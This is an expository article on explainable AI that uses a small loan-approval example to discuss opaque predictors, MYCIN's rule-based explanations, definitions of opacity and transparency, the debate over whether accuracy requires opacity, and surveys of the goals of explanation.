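# Explainable AI and opaque machine-learning predictors: the goals of explanation and their conflicts

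## Opaque predictors and how explainable AI began

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research into making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such programs recognise speech, filter spam and score credit applications. Many work well even though nobody, including their makers, can follow how a given input leads to a given output. Researchers call this opacity. It matters most when a person, such as a doctor or lender, is accountable for a decision.

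### A predictor and its training

A predictor is a function from inputs to outputs that a learning algorithm has derived from examples. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as approximating an unknown function from a training set, which is a list of pairs (x, y) where x is an input and y is its expected output. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam".

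A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applicants. It records three features of each applicant, using 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (I), high debt (D), and an address in a certain district (P). In that order, the code 110 stands for someone with a high income and high debt who lives outside the district. The bank's predictor approves everyone with a high income except those who have high debt and live in the district.

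| High income (I) | High debt (D) | In the district (P) | Applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 300 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 150 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 80 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 70 | reject |

The predictor approves 550 people and rejects 450. The address determines the decision for the 200 applicants who have both a high income and high debt, and makes no difference for the other 800. This example is small enough to check by hand, but real predictors are not. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of rows, so thirty features give more than a billion, and many real inputs are images or texts.

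The table shows what the predictor does but not how it does it. The predictor might be a neural network, the kind most notorious for being opaque. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A single unit is enough for the loan predictor. It computes 4I − 2D − 2P − 1 and approves the loan if the result is above zero. An applicant of type 110 scores 1 and gets the loan, while one of type 111 scores −1 and does not.

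In practice nobody picks those numbers. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes the usual method, backpropagation. The designer chooses a cost function C, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the expected ones. The algorithm then works out, for every weight w, how C would change if w changed slightly, and shifts w in the direction that lowers the cost:

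Δw ∝ −∂C/∂w

Suppose the loan unit's sum goes through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Early in training, the unit outputs 0.30 for an applicant of type 110 who is marked "approve" (1) in the training set. With cross-entropy, the cost function that Craven recommends for classification, the derivative for each weight is (output − target) × input. This is −0.70 for income, debt and the bias, and 0 for the district, whose input was 0. One training step with a step size of 0.1 raises the income and debt weights and the bias by 0.07 each, which moves the output for this applicant from 0.30 to about 0.35.

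The weight on debt has gone up, although debt counts against an applicant in the finished predictor. Other examples will bring it down again. A trained weight is the result of many small adjustments, and no one could explain any single adjustment in lending terms. In a network with several layers, the algorithm must also divide the error among units that are not directly connected to the output, which it does by working backwards from the output layer.

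### Why the numbers are not symbols

Calling a network's knowledge "sub-symbolic" requires a definition, because numbers are symbols in the everyday sense. Ciatto and colleagues adopt an older definition, under which a representation is symbolic if it has a set of symbols, grammatical rules for combining them in indefinitely many ways, and a possible meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. The rule "Approve if income is high and it is not the case that debt is high and the address is in the district" meets all three conditions. So does a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to reach a decision. The arrays of numbers inside a network generally don't, because their fixed size rules out free combination and single entries usually mean nothing on their own.

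The last claim needs care, because it is not true of every array. The input 110 is an array in which each number has a clear meaning, and Ciatto and colleagues call such a representation local. The single loan unit is readable for the same reason: its −2 for debt is simply what high debt costs an applicant. The trouble starts with hidden units, which stand between the inputs and the output. Suppose the bank's network has two of them,

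h₁ = 3I − 3D + P  
h₂ = I + D − 3P

and approves whenever h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This network gives exactly the same eight outputs as before. But someone who inspected h₁ alone would conclude that an address in the district helps an applicant, and someone who inspected h₂ alone would conclude that high debt does. Neither is so. The knowledge that debt and district count against people lies in the two units together, and researchers call a representation of this sort distributed.

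Here a reader can add the two lines and get back 4I − 2D − 2P. This does not work in real networks, because each hidden unit puts its sum through a curved function before passing it on. Craven gives this as one of several reasons why networks are hard to interpret. The effect of one feature may also depend on the values of others, as the effect of the district does in the loan table. A concept that matters in the domain may correspond to a pattern across many hidden units, and each of those units may play a part in many such patterns. The number of parameters is another obstacle. The networks Craven had in mind in 1996 had hundreds or thousands of parameters. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reports that current ones have millions and in some cases trillions.

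### Basic kinds of explanation

Engineers can make a model understandable by building one that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read the model itself. The standard example is a short decision tree, and a tree of three questions would do for the loan predictor. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which produces a separate account of a model that has already been trained. Writing a model in symbols does not by itself make it readable. Stan and colleagues point out that size and presentation matter too, and most readers could not follow a tree with ten thousand branches.

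Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output or a small region of inputs. For example, the predictor rejected this applicant, of type 111, because she has high debt and lives in the district. A bank might add that she would have got the loan with lower debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. A global explanation covers the whole model, as the one-sentence rule does for the invented bank.

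A common way to explain a large, opaque model globally is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it and that people read in its place. How far people can rely on the surrogate depends on how well it imitates the original. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the two models give the same output. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik computed fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which a decision tree agreed with the network it was meant to describe.

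Suppose an analyst sums up the loan predictor as "approve everyone with a high income". This surrogate agrees with the predictor on every row of the table except 111, which covers 50 applicants, so its fidelity over the bank's 1,000 applicants is 95%. Fidelity depends on the distribution of applicants, so the distribution has to be stated. Among the 200 applicants with high income and high debt, the same surrogate agrees with the predictor on only 150, or 75%.

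Fidelity measures how often a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates, whereas accuracy measures how often outputs match the correct answers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would therefore reproduce all of its model's mistakes. On a set of heart-disease cases, Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed with the networks 94.1% of the time. The trees were right 81.8% of the time and the networks 84.5%.

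### From rule traces to the revival of 2016

People wanted explanations from AI programs well before neural networks were in wide use. The best-known early case is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and their treatment. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of if-then rules supplied by specialists. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

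*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a command called RULE, which Edward Shortliffe, the program's main developer, had added for debugging. RULE displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At the project's weekly meetings, the group recognised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis then turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

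*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, shows how MYCIN responded to the WHY and HOW commands. In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, the program replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category, listed three facts already established about the organism, and printed the rule that needed the answer as a fourth. A second WHY moved up a level, to the rule that needed the category. HOW traced earlier findings back to their sources. The program cited another rule when asked how it had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, and referred the physician to his answer to question 11 when asked about the staining result.

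Nobody had to write these explanations in advance. The rules were built from a stock of 60 pieces, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule, including one added the day before. It also kept a record of its goals, the rules it had tried for each, and whether those rules had succeeded or failed. The physician used WHY and HOW to move up and down that record. The physician therefore read a translation of the rules that had produced the advice, a kind of explanation that a neural network cannot provide.

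*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports, however, that MYCIN lacked what its makers called support knowledge, the underlying mechanism that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. The program could show that it had used the rule about *Neisseria*, but it could not tell a student why the rule was medically sound.

Stan and colleagues write that the field largely set explanation aside as it moved to learned models in the 1990s and 2000s. That is true of the mainstream, but a smaller line of research, called rule extraction, continued. It aimed to recover from a trained network the kind of rules that MYCIN's programmers had typed in. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik proposed a method in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* for networks that had started out from rules supplied by people. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed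 Representations*, took on networks whose knowledge is spread over many units. By 1995 there was enough of this work for a critical survey, *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Andrews and colleagues warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain.

Craven illustrates the task with a network of one unit and five yes/no inputs. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit outputs "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules describe it completely. The output is "yes" if the first three inputs are on, if the first and second are on and the fifth is off, or if the first and third are on and the fifth is off. The fourth input, whose weight is zero, appears in none of the rules. Five yes/no inputs allow only 32 cases, so an exact description must exist. It is hard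 to find a description of a large network that is short enough to read and still close to what the network does, and the extraction algorithms of the time tackled this problem in quite different ways.

Interest in explainable AI became widespread only around 2016. By then, the success of deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, had brought opaque models into prominent use. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, and its 37th move in one game astonished experts. Stan and colleagues recount that David Silver of DeepMind admitted he had no insight into the choice until much later analysis. Also in 2016, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many people read as giving citizens some right to an explanation of automated decisions. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called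 Explainable AI the same year. IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences, held its first workshop on the subject in 2017.

The methods that became popular in those years were mostly post-hoc and local. LIME (2016) fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one input, SHAP (2017) divides the credit for one output among the input features, and saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. None of these methods produces anything like a MYCIN rule, and dissatisfaction with that helped revive interest in symbolic approaches. Ciatto and colleagues found 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from predictors and 117 for injecting it into them. A review by Stan and colleagues of 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 suggests that the balance has since shifted. Among these studies, extraction levelled off after 2020, while injection and systems that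 combine neural and symbolic parts from the start kept growing. The review covered only highly ranked journals and conferences, so the trend may be weaker in the wider literature.

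## What opacity is, and whether accuracy requires it

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, applies the term "black box" both to models whose calculations are too complicated for a person to understand and to models that are proprietary. A company can end the secrecy of a proprietary model by publishing it, but publication doesn't make complicated calculations easier to understand.

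Two imaginary lenders show the difference. One scores applicants by hand, using a card of five rules that it keeps secret: start at −1, add 4 for a high income, subtract 2 for high debt, subtract 2 for an address in the district, and approve anyone who ends above zero. These rules use the same numbers as the single loan unit. The other lender uses a neural network with a million weights and publishes all of them, along with the code.

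### Opaque to whom, and when

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or government may hide how a system works. The people examining the system may lack the technical skill to understand it. The third cause is scale, since learned systems may operate at a scale that even skilled people with full access can't follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's account of opacity of scale as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Ciatto and colleagues use the word "opacity" only for opacity of scale, and Creel also sets secrecy and lack of skill aside.

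The secret card is opaque only because the lender hides it, since anyone who could see it could use it. The network is published, but most applicants would lack the skill to read it. Hiring an expert would not help them much, because the network's size would make it hard for the expert to understand too.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell's scheme for giving causes of opacity without saying what opacity is. In the philosophy of science, Humphreys (2009) had already defined it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, writing about simulations whose steps are too many and too fast for anyone to check. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know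 all of those elements.

This makes opacity a relation between a process, a person and a moment. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people also use the word for a property of the system itself, and the two senses are easy to confuse. For Humphreys, the secret card is opaque to the applicant and transparent to the clerk who holds it. If the clerk leaks it, it stops being opaque to the applicant, although the card itself has not changed.

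The network is harder to classify because whether it is opaque depends on which elements are relevant. Its engineers can look up any weight, but they don't know how the weights work together to produce a rejection, so hardly anyone considers the network transparent to them. Humphreys deliberately leaves relevance open because it varies with the process and the person. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

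It is also hard to show that a particular network is essentially opaque. In the loan example, the network with two hidden units looked confusing until someone added its two lines together and recovered the simple score. Similarly, Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found an exact formula for a simulation model that scientists can now solve only step by step, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for large networks in general, but it doesn't follow that people could never have one.

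### What there is to know about a system

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a skilled person might want about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the input data and the hardware used.

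Zachary Lipton's notions, also from 2016, overlap with these. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation needed for the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure rather than the model it produces. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, classes all of Lipton's notions as intrinsic interpretability and uses "transparency" differently, for information about how people designed, tested and govern a system.

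The table shows how the six notions apply to the two lenders, on the assumption that a clerk has the card and an engineer has the network's weights and code.

| Kind of knowledge | The card, for the clerk | The network, for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Yes | No |
| Structural transparency | Yes | Partly: every step is traceable, but not what each contributes |
| Run transparency | Only with the applicant's file | Only with the file and a record of the run |
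| Simulatability | Yes, in seconds | No |
| Decomposability | Yes | For the inputs, but not for most hidden units |
| Algorithmic transparency | Does not arise, if people wrote the card | Yes: the training method is public |

For an applicant who has never seen the card, nearly every row of the first column would be "no". Once the lender publishes the card, the applicant is in the same position as the clerk. The network's column doesn't change, because the lender that uses the network has already published everything it has.

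The network is far from simulatable. If the engineer needs ten seconds to multiply an input by a weight and add the result, a million weights take ten million seconds, or about 116 days of nonstop work, for a single applicant. Creel argues that even completing this calculation would not be enough, because someone who has followed one path from input to output may know nothing about the others. A program might have one path that anybody can trace, such as one that immediately prints an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else. After 116 days, the engineer would have confirmed the network's rejection of this applicant but still couldn't explain it or predict what the network would do with the next one.

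Algorithmic transparency is the easiest kind to mistake for something more useful. The engineer can explain backpropagation completely, down to the derivative for each weight. That explains how the network came to have weights that fit the training examples, but not what those weights do with an applicant of type 110.

Creel stresses that each kind of transparency can occur without the others, as run transparency illustrates. Suppose an applicant with a high income and high debt has moved out of the district, but her file still has the old address. She is of type 110, but the clerk scores her as 111, so she ends at −1 and gets no loan. The card and the clerk's arithmetic are both correct, and only the record of what went into this calculation reveals the mistake. Creel's own examples include telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the memory and corrupt the data, which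 reading the program would not reveal.

Software can be opaque even when it involves no machine learning. Climate models grow over many years as scientists add modules for oceans, ice and clouds, and programmers add patches that have no principled basis but make the modules work together. Creel counts these patches as an obstacle to functional transparency, because nobody can say any longer which algorithm the whole program carries out. Cosmologists had a structural problem with two standard software packages, although people had written every line of the code and others could read it. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through both packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that the field had not known about.

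### The argument that opacity is a defect

The argument for demanding explanations rarely appears in full. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who makes a consequential decision about another person must be able to give reasons for it.
2. An opaque model gives no reasons for its outputs.
3. So anyone who decides on the strength of an opaque model alone has no reasons to give.
4. So people should either explain such a model or keep it out of consequential decisions.

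Mittelstadt notes that nobody needs to know how a model works where errors do little harm or where only predictive performance counts. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, researchers developed machine learning essentially for low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an occasional error does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

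The claim that opaque models give no reasons is plausible for large networks. Creel writes that such systems contain the information needed to produce an output, but not always in a form that a person, however skilled, can take as a reason. For example, a complete printout of a diagnostic network's activations would not help a doctor understand why it predicted a disease.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts most of this argument but rejects the option of explaining opaque models. She holds that explaining them, instead of building interpretable ones, tends to perpetuate bad practice and can do catastrophic harm, partly because a surrogate may misdescribe the model it stands for. She recommends designing models to be readable from the start. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues argue, as reported in HealthExec's *Explainable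 AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that the black box still makes the decisions even when a surrogate accompanies it. A lender that cites the surrogate's rule may therefore give a reason other than the one that determined the decision.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that these approximations can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task. This defence and Rudin's attack share the assumption that a decision needs reasons behind it, which other critics doubt.

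### Medicine without mechanisms

The best-known counterexamples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. In both cases they could justify a prescription with evidence that the drug helps, without explaining why it does.

Explanations have also misled doctors. For a long time surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was clear and persuasive, but clinical trials showed it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which researchers expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial after those who took it developed more cancers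 than those who did not. If careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation, demanding explainable models could keep hospitals from using the systems that work best. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to writers who call the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice".

The objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A doctor may have a reason to rely on a drug (it passed its trials) without having a reason why this patient will respond. The first premise is ambiguous about which kind the decision-maker must have. If a reason to rely is enough, an opaque model's good test record can provide it, and the second premise is false.

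Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, describes the same split in the debate over Humphreys' definition. Juan Durán reads "epistemically relevant" as relevant to justifying a result. Durán and Nico Formanek add that extensive testing may justify a model's outputs even if nobody understands the model. On that reading, the million weights may not be relevant elements, and a well-tested network might hardly count as opaque. Boge thinks this is too narrow, because people also want understanding, which is as much an epistemic good as justification. He also cites philosophers who doubt that testing alone is enough. Eamon Duede suggests that judging a model's reliability may require knowing whether it obeys certain principles, and Luigi Scorzato argues that uncertainty is harder to assess in a less interpretable model.

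Rich Caruana and colleagues report on a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It also ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals typically send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowers their risk. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would endanger asthmatic patients. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that people could read, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

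Both sides can cite this case. The network was right about who dies under existing care. A sceptic about interpretability can say that the hospital would instead want to know who needs care, and should test the model on that question before using it. A defender can reply that people test for the failures they think of, whereas someone reading a model can discover that it counts asthma as protective without having anticipated that failure. The usual test of a predictor also differs from a drug trial. In a randomised trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and withhold it from others, so they learn what the drug does. A test on stored records shows only that the model's outputs match what happened under whatever care the patients had at the time.

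Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability in medicine. One practical argument for it is that an accurate system helps nobody if people refuse to use it. Boge retells how a conference asked its audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing the patient and a robot with a 2% chance, where nobody knew how the robot worked or could ask it questions. All but one chose the human. This is a reason to explain the robot if an explanation would change people's minds. But it is equally a sign that people can want explanations more than is good for them, and the choice was only hypothetical.

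### The charge of a double standard

The robot's audience didn't ask how the human surgeon worked either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and co-authors suspect a double standard, in which people demand more transparency from machines than human decision-makers provide, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

Medical practice supports them to some extent. Doctors constantly adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that go beyond the evidence from trials. It may be unclear what information they used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have made the same decision. A program is easier to examine than a doctor in one respect, because anyone with access can run it on ten thousand old cases, measure its errors and revise it.

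Still, most predictors cannot reconsider a decision in response to an objection, as people ordinarily can. A loan officer who turns someone down can hear an objection, recognise that the address is out of date and change the decision. The officer's stated reasons may be partly rationalisation, but they give the applicant something to contest. Explanations can also help to establish who is responsible. Boge discusses a hypothetical case from Kevin Baum and colleagues in which an automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last, possibly because she is a Black woman. If the system outputs only a ranking, it is unclear whom to hold accountable. An employee who had a suitable explanation of the recommendation, and still followed the recommendation, could bear direct responsibility for the decision.

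The charge of a double standard is therefore fair against anyone who demands a full account of a network's inner workings but accepts a sentence or two from a human. It is weaker against someone who wants every decision, human or machine, to come with a reason that the affected person can check and dispute.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and that people mostly want it as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination, which they might reach in other ways. If a bank wants to know whether its model treats two groups alike, it can compare the outputs for the two groups without knowing how the model works. The argument is right about many uses, but how far it applies depends on how well the alternatives work in a given setting. In lending, testing is incomplete because the hypothetical bank can check whether the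 550 people it approved repaid their loans, but never finds out whether the 450 it rejected would have. Its test results therefore provide little evidence of how often the model rejects people who would have repaid, which is the mistake rejected applicants care about most. In medical imaging, by contrast, a later biopsy can often be used to check both positive and negative predictions.

The argument that opacity is a defect, then, does not hold as a general rule. It is strongest when a decision affects a particular person who could contest it if she knew the grounds, and when outcomes provide only weak checks on the model. It is much weaker when doctors can quickly verify an output. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides in medicine and reaches a similarly mixed conclusion that there is a compelling case against letting opaque algorithms act autonomously, but not against all medical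 AI that lacks explainability.

### The supposed price in accuracy

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that a readable model will predict less accurately. If it doesn't, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing one, and the charge of lethal prejudice no longer applies. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) describe one camp that holds that accuracy and explainability are inversely related, and another that holds that this trade-off is uncommon in practice.

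Ciatto and colleagues belong to the first camp and start their review of symbolic methods from the trade-off. They write that several experts have observed it empirically, and they reproduce a familiar kind of chart in which better-performing families of models rank lower on interpretability. They also admit that the chart is informal, because there is no agreed measure of interpretability. Its single point for decision trees is especially doubtful, because it covers both short trees and enormous ones.

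A little mathematics shows what must be true and what need not be. Let M be all the models a bank could use, and let R be those among them that people can read. Since every model in R is also in M,

lowest error in R ≥ lowest error in M

The best readable model cannot be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but it can be equally accurate, as in the loan example, where a short tree reproduces the predictor exactly. Training also rarely finds the best possible model, readable or not, so a carefully built readable model may be more accurate than an opaque one in practice.

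Whether there is a loss depends partly on how features interact. One popular readable family, generalised additive models, gives each feature its own contribution and adds the contributions up. The loan card is an additive model with a cut-off, and it gets all eight rows right. Now suppose that, among high earners, people with neither high debt nor a district address repay, people with both repay as well, and people with exactly one of the two default. An additive model would give debt a score f(D) and district a score g(P), and approve when the sum exceeds some cut-off t. To be right about all four groups it needs

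f(0) + g(0) > t and f(1) + g(1) > t  
f(0) + g(1) ≤ t and f(1) + g(0) ≤ t

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) > 2t. Adding the two in the bottom line shows that the same sum is at most 2t. These cannot both be true, so the additive model must get at least one group wrong, whatever scores it uses.

Some readable models can handle this case. A tree that splits on debt and then on district classifies every group correctly, as does an additive model with one extra term for the combination of the two features. The problem grows with the number of features involved. If the same pattern extended to twenty features, so that the outcome depended on whether an even number of them were present, an exact tree would need more than a million branches. Yet the short sentence "approve if an even number of the twenty answers is yes" states the same rule. How much accuracy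 a readable model must sacrifice therefore depends on the language in which it may be written, as well as on the data.

### What recent comparisons found

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes the expected pattern. Additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by interactions among many features. They remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a named feature, particularly when the dataset is small. Augmenting plain decision trees, typically by combining many of them, greatly improves performance but makes the model less interpretable, so higher accuracy sometimes comes with more opacity on tabular data too.

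*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) is much broader, covering sixteen interpretable methods and 216 real tabular datasets. For regression, where the output is a number, the ranking was predictable and two methods dominated. These were the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model that can include terms for pairs of features, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification, where the output is a category such as approve or reject, no stable ranking emerged, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity did not help in choosing a method. Methods that explicitly look for sparse models took significantly longer to train, and this extra time is the paper's "interpretability tax".

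This ranks readable methods against each other, so it does not by itself show how far the best of them trail opaque models. It does show the risk in the common shortcut of judging all readable methods by one. A bank that finds one readable classifier weaker than a neural network and concludes that accuracy requires opacity may have tried the wrong classifier.

*XNNTab* (2025) directly compares a neural network designed to be interpretable with opaque models. The network uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the values of hidden units as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can give each feature a meaning. On two of the datasets, CH and GE, it performed about as well as all the opaque baselines, including XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. On a third, AD, it was comparable to an ordinary neural network and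 slightly worse than XGBoost and random forests. Compared with more specialised networks from the literature, it performed best on GE but worse than one of them on another dataset, CO. The comparisons with specialised networks are less reliable because the figures for those networks come from their own papers, which used different training procedures.

XNNTab also outperformed the existing interpretable models on every dataset except CR, where it tied with logistic regression. It only matched the opaque models on CH and GE, so those models must have outperformed the older interpretable ones there. This is evidence that the older methods involved a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that better design can narrow or close it. The test is limited because XNNTab's designers were comparing their own method with its competitors. XNNTab is also still a neural network, so its readability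 depends on the meanings people attach to the features it has learned.

Rudin denies that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for structured data, where the columns are meaningful. The comparisons support the weaker claim that the accuracy gap on tabular data is often small, sometimes absent, and hard to predict for classification. They do not justify a bank in assuming a gap without checking. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes further than Rudin and says it is unclear whether anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision. It also observes that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the popularity of opaque models is poor evidence that they are necessary.

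### Why images and language are different

These findings do not carry over to photographs, sound or text. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, notes that the variables in tabular data have an intuitive meaning, and that random forests and boosted trees may suit such data better than deep networks do. Deep networks are most useful for high-dimensional, unstructured data.

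People can understand a rule about debt because they already know what debt is. Even a small greyscale photograph, 100 by 100 pixels, has 10,000 inputs, each a level of brightness, and no one has a use for a rule that begins "if pixel 4,017 is darker than 0.3". Moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of those inputs, but the photograph still shows a cat. Words are more meaningful than pixels, but their contribution depends heavily on the words around them, as "bad" does in "not bad at all", and an additive model cannot capture that kind of interaction.

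In a loan table, people decided before training began which features were worth recording, such as income, debt and address. With images and language, the model has to learn its own features, and in a neural network these are usually spread over many hidden units. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* says that trees do not outperform neural networks on problems with very large datasets and poorly defined features.

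Rudin lists computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace opaque ones. An interpretable vision model must learn parts that people can recognise, such as a beak or the edge of a tumour, and base its output on them. Such a model is much harder to build than a short decision tree over columns that a bank has already named.

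## What explanations are meant to achieve

Krishnan's argument that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends leaves open what those ends are. According to *Goals of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, papers that propose new methods rarely discuss the goals the methods serve, and the textbook had no chapter on goals until its third edition. Several surveys have tried to list the goals, but their lists differ a good deal.

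### Three lists of goals

The shortest list, in Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), gives four reasons to explain a system: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it and to discover new knowledge. Later surveys differ on what "control" means. In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), it means debugging, while in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), it means that users can identify and correct mistakes. Under either definition, control is hard to separate from improvement, and *Goals of Interpretability* merges the two.

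In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 contributions and found that almost none fully agreed on the goals of explanation. They identified nine goals and the main audiences for each.

| Goal | What people hope to gain | Main audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions |
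| Causality | Hints about which relationships may be causal | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
| Transferability | Knowledge of where else the model would work | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Information that connects the output to the user's own decision | Everyone |
| Confidence | Knowledge of how robust and stable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
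| Fairness | Exposure of bias in the model or its data | People affected by decisions, regulators |
| Accessibility | A part for non-experts in improving the model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions |
| Interactivity | The ability to adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, people affected by decisions |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what the model has stored about people | People affected by decisions, regulators |

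Informativeness was the most common goal in the literature. Several authors call trustworthiness the primary aim of explainable AI, yet the review lists only nine works with that goal, and only one with the goal of privacy awareness. The nine goals also differ in kind. Robustness is a property of the model, whereas informativeness depends on what a person learns. Explaining a model can even conflict with privacy, because an outsider who learns what the model has stored may learn something about the people in its training data.

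Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from the people who want something from explainable AI: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide where to use a system) and regulators. From more than 100 publications they collected 29 things these groups want, such as usability, accountability and legal compliance. Most of the publications only claimed that explanations would help. Of the eleven empirical studies they list on trust, two found the hoped-for effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

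In one model, an explanation helps in three steps: a method supplies information, the information improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps the person get what they want. Separating these steps makes it easier to find out why an explanation failed. For example, an applicant may be unable to read a chart, or she may understand it but be unable to do anything about her situation.

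Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system is fair and whether a person can tell if it is fair. Explanations can always help people assess fairness, but they often do little to make the system fairer. If the hypothetical bank explains that it rejected some applicants because of their address, a regulator can judge whether that is fair, but the bank will keep rejecting those applicants until somebody changes the model or overrules it.

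### The purpose behind the explanation

Boge argues that lists like these mostly describe only the immediate aim of explaining. He borrows a distinction from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who asked why a warbler had migrated on 25 August. The proximate causes included a cold air mass that had arrived that day, and the ultimate causes included the lack of food in winter. Similarly, the proximate aim of explainable AI is always to explain some aspect of a model to somebody. The ultimate aim is whatever that person wants the explanation for, which may have nothing to do with explanation.

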